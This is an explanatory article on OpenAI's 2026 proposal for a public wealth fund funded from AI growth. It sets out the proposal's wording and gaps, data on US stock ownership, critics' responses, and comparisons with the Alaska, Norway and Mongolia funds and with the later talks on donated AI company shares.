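# OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that gives Americans a share of AI growth

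## What is a public wealth fund, and what did OpenAI propose?

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds shares, bonds, property or other assets. Many of these funds use their earnings to help pay for public services, and a few send part of the money directly to the population. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could send people money from the growth that artificial intelligence brings.

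The proposal takes up four sentences of OpenAI's 13-page policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered them as a starting point for discussion. Reporters, critics and supporters have since read a good deal into those four sentences, so the exact wording matters.

### Shares, valuations and company dividends

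A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has 1,000 shares and Maria holds ten of them, she has an equity stake of 1%. When the company makes a profit, its directors can pay some of it to shareholders as a dividend. If they pay out $20,000, each share earns $20 and Maria gets $200. The directors can also keep the profit and spend it on research or computers, and young companies that want to grow fast often pay no dividend. Most shares also carry a vote, for example on who sits on the board. A non-voting share earns its part of the profits but carries no vote.

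A company's valuation is the price of the whole company, calculated by multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares. If Maria's company has 1,000 shares and someone has just paid $500 for one, the valuation is $500,000. Nobody has paid that sum, and if all the shareholders tried to sell at once they would get less. The share price of a company on the stock market changes throughout the day, while a private company's dates from the last time investors bought in. OpenAI was still private when it published its paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that the company had closed a $110 billion private funding round and was preparing for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public.

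Companies that raise money this way usually issue new shares, which lowers the percentage that existing owners hold. This effect is called dilution. If Maria's company issues 250 new shares to an investor, Maria has ten shares out of 1,250, or 0.8%. She isn't necessarily poorer, because the company now has the investor's money.

A shareholder can get cash from shares by collecting dividends or by selling. If a fund held shares in AI companies that paid no dividends, it could become very valuable and still have little cash to hand out unless it sold some shares.

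### Funds that support a budget and funds that pay people

Every sovereign wealth fund needs seeding, an initial contribution of cash or shares. The fund then earns returns through dividends, interest, rent, and increases in the price of its assets. A payout rule sets how much of the fund the state may spend each year, usually as a percentage of the fund's average value over several years. Averaging keeps one very good or very bad year from changing the payments too much.

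A hypothetical $100 billion fund with a 4% payout rule, in a country of ten million people, would release $4 billion a year. If the fund supports the state budget, the money goes to the treasury, and the legislature decides whether to use it for schools, debt or a tax cut. Who gains depends on that decision, and most people never receive a payment from the fund. If the fund instead pays a citizen dividend, an equal payment to each eligible person, everyone gets $400. That is 2% of income for someone who earns $20,000 a year and 0.2% for someone who earns $200,000. But the legislature then has $4 billion less for public services than if the money had gone to the treasury.

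A citizen dividend also differs from a capital account, which is an investment account in one person's name. The account holder owns the assets in it and might be able to sell them or leave them to children. A person who receives a citizen dividend has no assets to sell, only a right to payments from a common fund for as long as the law provides for them.

### The wording of the proposal

Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, reprints the passage on the fund. Gardels edits *Noema*, a magazine of ideas.

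In the opening sentence, OpenAI proposed a fund that gives "every citizen" a "stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people "not invested in financial markets". OpenAI attached no test of income, age or work, but the wording leaves out the millions of residents who aren't citizens. OpenAI also didn't specify whether a stake would be legal title to a piece of the fund, as with a capital account, or simply the prospect of a payment.

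OpenAI then says the purpose is for people to "directly share in the upside" of the growth. "Upside" is an investor's term for potential gains. The passage doesn't mention losses, although a fund that holds shares can lose value.

In a sentence that is central to later debates, OpenAI called on AI companies and policymakers to decide jointly "how to best seed the Fund". It did not propose that either AI companies or taxpayers pay, and it offered no sum of its own. The sentence could imply that AI companies would contribute something, since there would otherwise be little reason to involve them. But it would also allow a government to agree with the companies that it would borrow the money and buy their shares at the market price. The companies would then gain a large new buyer for their shares instead of giving something up.

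Under the proposal, the fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets" that capture growth in AI companies and in "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying AI". Diversified means spread over many holdings, so that the failure of one does limited damage. If AI spreads through the economy as OpenAI expects, most large companies would eventually adopt it, and the fund could look much like an ordinary stock market fund. The wording would also allow the fund to hold mainly a handful of AI developers.

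Finally, returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", whatever their "starting wealth or access to capital". Because OpenAI wrote "could", a fund that kept all its returns for thirty years, or passed them to the Treasury, would contradict the spirit of the passage but not its wording. OpenAI also didn't write that the payments would be equal, though paying people regardless of their wealth suggests they would be.

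Press accounts have supplied several details that OpenAI left unspecified. The Next Web described a "nationally managed" fund "seeded in part by contributions from AI companies", but neither detail appears in OpenAI's four sentences. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* says returns "would" go to citizens, where OpenAI wrote "could", though it correctly reports that the company left the financing open. Semafor summed up the April idea as a fund of "donated equity", which fairly describes the talks about donated shares that became public in June, but not the paper. Gardels reprinted the passage and then imagined universal savings and investment accounts, which the passage doesn't mention.

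The comparison with Alaska, whose Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, also comes from reporters. The Next Web made it without attributing it to OpenAI, whose passage on the fund doesn't mention Alaska. The comparison does have some basis. According to Semafor, a person familiar with the talks between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Trump administration said that Altman envisioned a hybrid of the Alaskan fund and Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children. Altman may well have had Alaska in mind in April too, but the company left the comparison out of the paper, so readers can't use it to fill in details the paper leaves open, such as whether the payments would be yearly or equal.

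Quite a lot is missing that a legislator would need before drafting a bill:

- OpenAI gave no size for the fund, so nobody can tell from the paper whether a citizen might get ten dollars a year or several thousand.
- No company committed itself to a contribution in cash or shares, and there is no formula for what companies or the government would owe.
- There is no payout rule, and therefore no answer to how much the fund would pay out each year and how much it would keep to grow.
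- OpenAI didn't propose a manager. The fund could sit in the Treasury, in an independent agency or with a private firm, and each would have different people deciding what to buy and how to vote the shares.
- "Every citizen" leaves open whether children, prisoners and Americans abroad would qualify, and from what date.
- There is no timetable, either for setting up the fund or for the first payment.

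The fund is one of many ideas in the paper. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and automated labour, benefits that rise automatically when job losses pass a threshold, trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and cheap or free access to AI for everyone. The second half of the paper covers safety, including audits of the most powerful models and plans for containing dangerous systems.

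### Who owns shares now

In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI warned of a risk that "economic gains concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" even as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used. This is a reason for a public fund because a company's gains belong to its shareholders. If a few companies collect most of the gains from AI, most of those gains go to their owners. Everyone else benefits only indirectly, from cheaper or better products or from the taxes the companies pay.

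Figures on share ownership show who would gain if OpenAI is right that AI profits will concentrate in a few firms. We can't use them to predict whether that will happen, and competition might instead drive prices down and pass most of the benefit to customers.

The Federal Reserve surveys families about their finances every three years and published the latest results in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) gives the survey's figures on shares. In 2025, about 56% of families owned stock in some form, including through investment funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. The other 44% owned none. Only 19% held shares in individual companies directly. Among these direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, a gap that means a small number of very large portfolios hold most of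 the money.

Most American families already have some stake in the stock market, though for most of them it is small. The people OpenAI describes as "not invested in financial markets" are a large minority.

The poorer half of American households held an estimated 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds (pools of investments that many savers own together) in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, according to its *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 50th* (2026), which leaves about 87.3% for the richest tenth. The middle group's share peaked at 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002 and has since fallen by almost half. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains the method behind these estimates. Its economists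 take the total of each kind of asset that households own and divide it among wealth groups in the proportions that the survey found. They interpolate for the quarters between surveys and forecast for the quarters since the last one.

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the richest tenth of households held 88% of stocks and the poorer half held 0.6%. The 1.1% figure was a forecast, and a change in the underlying estimates may account for much of the difference, since poorer households are unlikely to have sold nearly half of their shares in three months. Either way, the poorer half's share is close to zero.

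These percentages leave out pensions and retirement accounts, where many middle-income families keep most of their stock. Liverance's outlet, 24/7 Wall St., calculated from the 2025 survey that the richest tenth's share falls to about 82% when retirement accounts are included. Gardels says the richest tenth own 93% of all equities, which is higher than any of these estimates and probably too high.

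Liverance reports that household stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If that rise followed the 88% and 0.6% split, about $9.4 trillion went to the richest tenth of Americans and about $64 billion to the poorer half. The real split would be somewhat less uneven if the total includes retirement accounts, but the richest tenth would still have gained far more.

If every citizen received an equal payment, roughly half of the money would go to the poorer half of the population, which now owns around 1% of the shares held outside retirement accounts. OpenAI's diagnosis holds up well on this point, and a fund of the kind it described would help address this imbalance, though how much would depend on the fund's size.

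### First reactions

Early critics mostly objected to who was proposing to spread ownership and to how little the proposal contained. Few objected to the idea itself. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected responses on the day of publication. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She did not dismiss the paper for this reason, and thought OpenAI was right that governments had fallen behind, but she did not want the debate to end with the company that started it.

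Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, was harsher. Leicht argued that changes on this scale take a lot of political effort and won't happen just because a company lists them. If OpenAI publishes such a list but does nothing to get it enacted, the list is, in Leicht's words, "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", because the company can point to it while no rules get made. Leicht added that the AI industry could counter this reading by putting its political money and lobbyists behind the agenda.

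The suspicion stemmed partly from OpenAI's record on AI regulation. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models and reports of incidents. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. OpenAI's 2026 paper proposes audits and incident reports. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making such rules or to the details of this bill, but concludes that the paper is marketing presented as policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a related complaint to Goldman about Leading the Future, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections) whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee had been campaigning against a New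 York politician who sponsored an AI safety law. Yet Calvin also found the paper "a real improvement" on OpenAI's vaguer earlier documents, and liked several of its safety proposals.

This record is relevant to how far to trust OpenAI to push for its own ideas, but much less relevant to whether a public fund would work. Someone who completely distrusts the company could still want the fund, and would have even more reason to ask for a written commitment on what the company will contribute.

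Two writers criticised the fund itself. Salvaggio wrote that it would in effect "enroll every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund", tying social programmes to the industry's success. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, likewise objected to making the public's welfare depend on the technology industry's booms and busts, and asked what would happen after a bad quarter. Wilkins argued that people need healthcare, food and housing that don't depend on the stock market. The financial risk is real, and the fund could also create a political one, since voters who expect a cheque from AI profits may become less keen on rules that would reduce those profits. But both writers overstate what OpenAI proposed. The fund could hold assets well beyond AI companies, which would soften the effect of a crash in that industry, though a general fall in the market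 would still reduce its value. Wilkins also presents the fund as a replacement for programmes such as unemployment insurance, but OpenAI's paper includes more flexible unemployment benefits and rapid cash assistance.

Gardels makes the fullest case for taking the paper seriously, while warning that anything from a large technology company deserves suspicion. Gardels argues that as machines do more of the work, more income goes to their owners and less to people who live on wages. Higher wages can't fix this if fewer people earn them, so the remedy has to be wider ownership. Gardels adds that OpenAI had produced something "more visionary and comprehensive" than elected politicians had, and calls on politicians to take up the ideas and make them serve the general interest. The economic argument depends on a forecast about wages that may be wrong, but the ownership figures already give it some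 support, because so few of the gains on shares go to people who live mainly on their pay.

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, credited OpenAI with putting the problem on paper but told Goldman that most of what it said was old. She said participants in the nine AI forums held by senators had already made all of these points. The problem, in her view, was "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms". Her criticism fits the passage on the fund, which leaves out nearly everything that would make up a mechanism.

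### The grants of August 2026

OpenAI invited people to respond by email. To support further work, it offered researchers grants of as much as $100,000, along with API credits worth up to $1 million. These credits are prepaid use of its models through a programming interface. It also said it would open a workshop in Washington in May to host discussions. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

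On 17 August the company announced 14 grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the total as $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits across all the projects. The average cash grant is about $71,000. The recipients include universities, a Brazilian hospital and think tanks of differing politics. Many of the projects are unrelated to sharing wealth, including some that study security or the use of AI in medicine.

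One project, by a think tank called the European Centre for International Political Economy, deals with funds directly. It will compare several ways of giving people a share in productive assets: employee ownership, citizen investment, ownership through pensions, social wealth funds and participation in intellectual property. A social wealth fund is one that a public body holds on behalf of the population. The comparison could be useful because OpenAI's paper proposed a fund without weighing it against the alternatives. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, will study how AI could change the sources of public revenue and assess options for taxing it, which is relevant to how a fund might be financed.

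None of the 14 project descriptions includes a design for the Public Wealth Fund that specifies its size, contributions and payout rule. OpenAI did not pledge any money or shares to such a fund in the announcement. It wrote that choices about how to distribute the benefits of AI "should not be made by technology companies alone". It also said it wanted independent groups to challenge its assumptions, although it is paying for their work. The projects will run for six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

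## How do existing public wealth funds work?

Anyone who sets up a public fund must decide where the money comes from, who owns the fund, what it buys, how much it pays out and who makes these decisions. OpenAI left most of these questions open. Alaska, Norway and Mongolia answered them very differently. Alaska sends residents part of what its fund earns, while Norway spends the returns through its national budget. Mongolia gave every citizen shares in a coal company and handed out cash before the mine had earned much.

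### Alaska

The Alaska Permanent Fund gets its money from oil and other minerals on state land. A company that extracts oil there pays the state a royalty, a share of the oil's value. In 1976 Alaskans voted to amend their constitution so that at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income would go into a permanent fund. According to Fortune (2023), the aim was to preserve some of the oil wealth for future generations.

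Fifty years later, the fund's income comes mainly from its investments. The fund was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). In the year to that date, it received $535 million in royalties, about 0.6% of its value, and earned 12.42% on its investments after fees. The corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports a total return of $114.5 billion since 1977. The state has distributed $51.4 billion of that through dividends and public services, and the rest is still in the fund.

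The state of Alaska owns its Permanent Fund, and residents have no shares in it. People who move away for good stop qualifying for the dividend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, a state agency, invests the money in shares, bonds, property and stakes in private companies. The governor appoints all six of its trustees, two of whom run state departments. The corporation's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists those two as the acting commissioner of revenue and the commissioner of transportation.

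The legislature, not the trustees, decides how much the state spends from the fund. The fund is divided into a principal and an earnings reserve. The constitution forbids spending the principal, which contains the royalties and any earnings the legislature has added to them. The reserve collects the investment income, and a simple majority of legislators can spend from it. In June 2026 the reserve held about $18 billion, of which $4.0 billion was already committed to the next year's withdrawal.

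Alaska paid its first dividend in 1982. The legislature had wanted to pay people more for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* because it discriminated against newer residents. The state sent every eligible resident $1,000 instead, and has paid all recipients equally ever since.

For more than thirty years after that, a formula set the amount. The state added up the fund's realised income over five years, took 21% of the total and paid out half of the result. Realised income means interest, rent, company dividends and profits on assets the fund has sold, but not price rises on assets it still holds. If the fund realised $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, 21% of which is $4.2 billion. The state would pay out half of that, $2.1 billion, so each of 700,000 recipients would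 get $3,000.

The formula did not tie the dividend to the rest of the state's budget. This caused little trouble while oil taxes and royalties paid for most public services. But Alaska had no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, and when oil prices collapsed in 2014, it faced deficits of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of the roughly $2,050 set by the formula.

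A state senator and two former senators sued and lost. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the dividend can be paid only if the legislature appropriates the money, and that the governor can veto the appropriation, as with almost any other spending. The formula is still in law, but it no longer guarantees a payment. Since 2017 the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) notes, and has paid less than the formula every year.

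In 2018 the legislature based payouts on the fund's market value instead of its income. The state can now withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six years (the rate was 5.25% until 2021). The withdrawal in the year to June 2026 was $3.8 billion. This was about 4% of the fund's value at the end of that year, because the average included years when the fund was smaller.

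The rule limits the total withdrawal but doesn't divide it between dividends and public services, so legislators argue over the split every year. The legislature set the 2025 dividend at $1,000 in a bill, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the expected cost at $685.3 million. That was about 18% of the withdrawal, which left 82% available for public services. Paying out the whole withdrawal would have given each recipient about $5,500, but legislators would then have had to find $3.1 billion elsewhere, more than the state spends on its education and health departments combined.

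The state now depends heavily on the fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) says it supplies "upwards of 66%" of Alaska's annual revenue, while the Juneau Empire reports that it covers 50 to 60% of the cost of state operations. By either measure, the fund provides the kind of support that most other states get from income and sales taxes. Cathy Giessel, the Republican majority leader in the state senate, told Fortune in 2023 that families had also come to rely more on the dividend as it grew. She thought they would need it less if the state had better jobs and pensions for public employees.

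Alaska's 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The basic $1,000 is the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest payment since 1982 after inflation (Juneau Independent, 2026). The extra $200 came from oil revenue, which had far exceeded forecasts because of the Iran war. In 2022, when oil prices were also high, residents got a basic dividend of $2,622 plus $662 for energy costs (Thiessen, *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident’s bank account on Tuesday*, 2022).

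The Juneau Empire observed that since 2020 Alaska lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Payments were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. High oil prices in 2022 and 2026 explain some of this, so the pattern doesn't prove that legislators were buying votes. But residents could better guess next year's payment from the oil price and the election calendar than from the fund's returns. The fund earned 12.42% in the year to June 2026, and the basic dividend didn't change.

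Under the 5% rule, the fund will shrink in real terms over the long run unless it earns about 5% a year plus inflation. In 2023 the Juneau Empire reported that the fund had earned 7.93% a year over five years against a target of 8.91%, and that independent observers thought the earnings reserve could run out within four years. Strong markets have since eased the problem. Even so, for the year to June 2026 the legislature didn't appropriate the estimated $1.5 billion needed to protect the principal, which it can't spend, against inflation. That money stayed in the reserve, where legislators can spend it.

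### Norway

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is much larger. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK. At ten kroner to the dollar, that is about $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund makes no payments to individuals and, despite its name, doesn't pay pensions.

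The money in Norway's fund comes from oil and gas. In its original budget for 2026, the government expected 557 billion kroner of petroleum revenue, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. Taxes on oil companies made up 54% of this, and most of the rest came from the state's stakes in oil and gas fields and its shares in the energy company Equinor. After expenses, the government expected 521 billion kroner for the fund. It planned to take out 452 billion to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending, which left 69 billion to save.

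Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) shows that from the first deposit in 1996 to June 2026, the Norwegian state put 6,285 billion kroner into the fund and withdrew 687 billion. Investment returns added 15,210 billion, about two thirds of the fund's value in June 2026.

The Norwegian people own the fund through their government and the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. The Storting passes the law that governs it, and the finance ministry sets the investment strategy and risk limits. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through a division called Norges Bank Investment Management. As in Alaska, the people who pick the investments don't decide how much the government spends.

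Norway's fund invests only abroad. Spending all the oil money at home would push up prices and the krone, which would hurt other exporters. Buying Norwegian companies would tie the country's savings to the same economy as its wages and taxes. In June 2026 shares made up 72.1% of the fund and bonds 25.8%, with the rest in property and renewable energy. At the end of 2025 it held shares in 7,201 companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, and on average owned 1.5% of the world's listed companies. It can't hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, except in listed property companies.

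This means Norwegians already share in the growth of AI. Norges Bank Investment Management credits the fund's 15.1% return in 2025 partly to optimism about AI, and the three companies that contributed most were Nvidia, Alphabet and Broadcom. By June 2026 technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares. The fund bought these shares at market prices with money from oil and earlier investments, rather than receiving them as donations from AI companies.

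Since 2001, Norway's guideline has been that withdrawals from its fund should, over time, match the fund's expected real return, meaning its return after inflation. If the fund earns 5% and prices rise by 2%, the real return is 3%, and the government can spend that 3% without reducing the fund's purchasing power. The government originally expected a real return of 4% and lowered this estimate to 3% starting with the 2018 budget. It aims to spend about 2.7% in normal years so that it can spend more in a recession.

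The percentage applies to an adjusted figure that leaves out temporary swings in tax revenue and unemployment benefits, so the actual withdrawal can be quite different. By that adjusted measure, the government planned to spend 579.4 billion kroner in 2026, or 2.8% of the fund. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) lowered the percentage to 2.7%. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported in October that the government has proposed 608.4 billion kroner for 2027, again 2.7%.

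That comes to almost 109,000 kroner per resident, or nearly $11,000 at the same exchange rate. People receive it as hospitals, schools, defence and lower taxes, so someone who is often ill may gain far more than $11,000 a year, and someone who rarely uses public services much less. This arrangement suits people who trust their government to spend well more than people who want money they can spend as they like.

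Norway's system shares a weakness with Alaska's. The fund was due to cover 26.8% of government spending in 2026, up from 21.5% in 2024, and the government acknowledges that this makes its budget more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the markets. In 2025, the fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, a loss of more than three years' spending from the fund, before it recovered. Under the guideline, the government should adjust gradually over several years after such a fall. But it is only a guideline, and Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a debate in Norway over whether to add a spending rule.

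In 2022 the fund lost 14.1% on its investments, or 1,637 billion kroner, yet ended the year worth slightly more than at the start. Oil and gas prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government added 1,090 billion kroner. A weaker krone, which raises the value of foreign assets in kroner, made up the rest.

### Mongolia

Mongolia's cash payments and free shares are the closest precedent for giving people a stake in an industry before it makes much money. At the time, the country's Human Development Fund collected mining revenue and paid it out to citizens, and there was no large investment fund. Parliament approved the Human Development Fund's income and spending each year as part of the budget, and no payout rule required it to keep any of the money.

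In Mongolia's 2009 presidential election, before the revenue had come in, the two main parties pledged up to 1.5 million tugrik for every citizen, about $1,060, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Mining brought in much less than the parties had expected. At the end of 2009 parliament authorised 120,000 tugrik each, about $92, or 8% of the largest promise. Citizens got 70,000 tugrik in February 2010 and the rest in smaller instalments that year. In 2011 the state paid everyone 21,000 tugrik a month, around $15, and also helped with tuition fees.

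The government also promised people part of Tavan Tolgoi, an enormous coal deposit in the Gobi Desert. A state company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, manages most of it. The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *536 SHARES PER EACH MONGOLIAN CITIZEN* (2011) set out the plan that April. Everyone born before 31 March would get 536 free shares, for a total of 1.5 billion shares among 2.796 million people. Officials would record the shares with a stamp in each citizen's Human Development Fund account booklet.

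The allocation then doubled to 1,072 shares each. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* describes a 2011 decision to privatise 20% of the company in this way. GoGo Mongolia's *Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi to pay dividends within this quarter* says that 14.75% went to citizens under a parliamentary resolution of April 2012. The plan may have been 20%, with citizens ending up with 14.75%.

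People couldn't sell the shares on a stock exchange because the company wasn't listed. Before the 2012 parliamentary election, the government offered to buy the shares. According to a news report from that time, reposted on assa.mn, more than half of the country took the cash, which cost the state about $1 billion, a tenth of the country's yearly output. A Democratic Party candidate told the reporter that 1,072 shares were equivalent to 1 million tugrik, about $770 at the time. If half of 2.8 million people sold at that price, the state would have paid close to $1.1 billion, so the report's figure is plausible.

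The mine was barely developed, and the profits meant to pay for this hadn't arrived. In effect, the government had promised people a sum of money and given them shares that it declared to be worth that sum, though nobody had tested the price in a market. It then bought the shares back with money from the same budget that had to pay for schools and roads.

Brookings noted early in 2012 that the state had scheduled another distribution for July, around the time of the election, and that many observers saw it as one more exaggerated campaign promise. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, opposition politicians and economists widely criticised the payments, arguing that giving cash to every citizen brought no significant long-term benefit and took money from public investment. The universal payments ended in mid-2012, and a programme for children replaced them that October.

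More than a decade after the government first announced the shares, GoGo Mongolia reported that every citizen could collect a dividend of 350,000 tugrik, roughly $100, from the coal company, up from around 100,000 in earlier payments. Mongolia also set up a National Wealth Fund in 2024, with a savings account for each citizen. GoGo Mongolia reported that each account held 135,000 tugrik. By law, people can use the money only for healthcare and education. These accounts are much closer to capital accounts than to the cash payments of 2010, and it is much harder for politicians to hand out the money just before an election.

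### How OpenAI's proposal compares

The table uses the latest figures for Alaska and Norway. The column on Mongolia describes the schemes of 2010 to 2012.

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Mongolia's cash and share schemes | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of money** | At least 25% of state mineral royalties, plus investment returns | Oil and gas taxes, state stakes in oil and gas, plus investment returns | Mining revenue and shares in a state coal company | Open: policymakers and AI companies would work it out |
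| **Owner** | The state | The Norwegian people, through the state | The state owned the cash fund; citizens owned the shares | Open: "every citizen" would have a "stake" |
| **Investments** | Shares, bonds, property and private companies | Shares in about 7,200 companies, bonds, property and renewable energy, all abroad | One coal company | "Diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and firms that use AI |
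| **Payout rule** | Up to 5% of average value a year; no fixed split between dividends and services | Expected real return of about 3% a year, as a guideline | None | None |
| **Who decides** | Trustees invest; the legislature sets withdrawals and dividends; the governor can veto | The central bank invests under finance ministry rules; parliament votes on spending | Government and parliament, year by year | Open |
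| **Size** | $91.9 billion (June 2026) | 22,014 billion kroner (September 2026) | No lasting fund | Open |
| **What each person gets** | $1,200 in 2026 | No payment; the money supports the budget | 120,000 tugrik in 2010, 21,000 a month in 2011, and 1,072 shares | Open: returns "could" go to citizens |

The main difference is the source of the money, shown in the first row. Alaska and Norway began with public revenue, and Mongolia with a coal deposit that already belonged to the state. Their governments had to decide whether to spend, save or give away this wealth, but they didn't have to take it from anyone first. When Alaska puts royalties into its fund, legislators have less to spend that year, but no private owner loses anything.

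OpenAI's fund would have to start with assets the public doesn't yet own. If AI companies gave it new shares for free, this would dilute the stakes of existing shareholders, including employees and pension savers. If the government bought the shares instead, it would have to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow. Someone would have a reason to resist in each case, which may be why OpenAI left the decision about how to fund it initially to later talks.

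More than half of Norway's petroleum revenue is tax on companies' profits, so there is a precedent for a fund financed by taxes on one very profitable industry. But oil suits this kind of tax unusually well. If a barrel costs $20 to produce, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $80, the other $60 is economic rent, which is income above what was needed to get anyone to drill. The state can take most of that $60 and companies will still want to drill, and they can't move the oil field. AI companies may earn rents too, but these are harder to measure, and the companies can move some of their work and profits abroad.

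Oil also brings in new money every year. That money helped offset losses in Norway's fund in 2022, and it let Alaska's fund grow for decades before the state came to depend on it. A single gift of shares would not provide yearly income of this kind. If the shares lost half their value, the fund would be half as large until they recovered or someone put in more.

The successful funds also diversified a risky, concentrated source of wealth. Norway used its oil revenue to buy small stakes in thousands of companies. Like Mongolia's citizens, a fund that started with donated AI shares would begin with its money in one industry, and much of the shares' value would come from profits that investors expected but the companies hadn't yet made. The fund could sell some of the shares and buy other investments, which OpenAI's wording about diversified assets would allow. Mongolia's government offered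 people cash for their shares before the mine had the profits to support the price, and taxpayers had to cover the cost.

What a fund can pay out also depends on its size. Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, which supports a $1,200 dividend and a large part of the state budget. A national fund would need more than $40 trillion to hold as much per person.

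## Could donated company shares start the fund?

Donated shares could start a fund without taxpayer money. Sam Altman has suggested that each leading American AI developer donate a 5% stake. No company had committed to a donation when reporters last covered the talks in detail, in July 2026. As of early December, neither the White House nor any AI company appears to have announced an agreement, an order or a refusal.

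### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Altman put the idea to President Trump in early 2025, more than a year before OpenAI published its policy paper. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* made this public on 4 June 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter. Altman had raised the idea again with senior officials in the weeks before the article. They discussed a version in which companies would voluntarily give shares to the government, which could use the returns for public purposes such as a payment to every household. Several of NOTUS's sources warned that a deal might never happen.

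That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock for a public fund, and Altman asked to meet with him. They talked for nearly an hour, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support 50%.

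On 5 June Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* reported that people in the industry had mentioned stakes of 1% to 5%. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump said of the AI companies, "I have spoken to all of them", and expected their executives at the White House "probably next week".

That meeting had not taken place by 17 June, when Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* described a disagreement within the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into children's Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. They had not decided, and most of the industry apart from OpenAI was very hard to persuade. Two days later, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US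 AI firms* (Morales, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake and preferred it to giving away cash.

The 5% figure became public in early July, when the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested every leading American AI developer contribute that portion of its shares. According to Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake*, the companies would put their shares into a single investment vehicle modelled on Alaska's fund. Altman had discussed the plan with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. The talks were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

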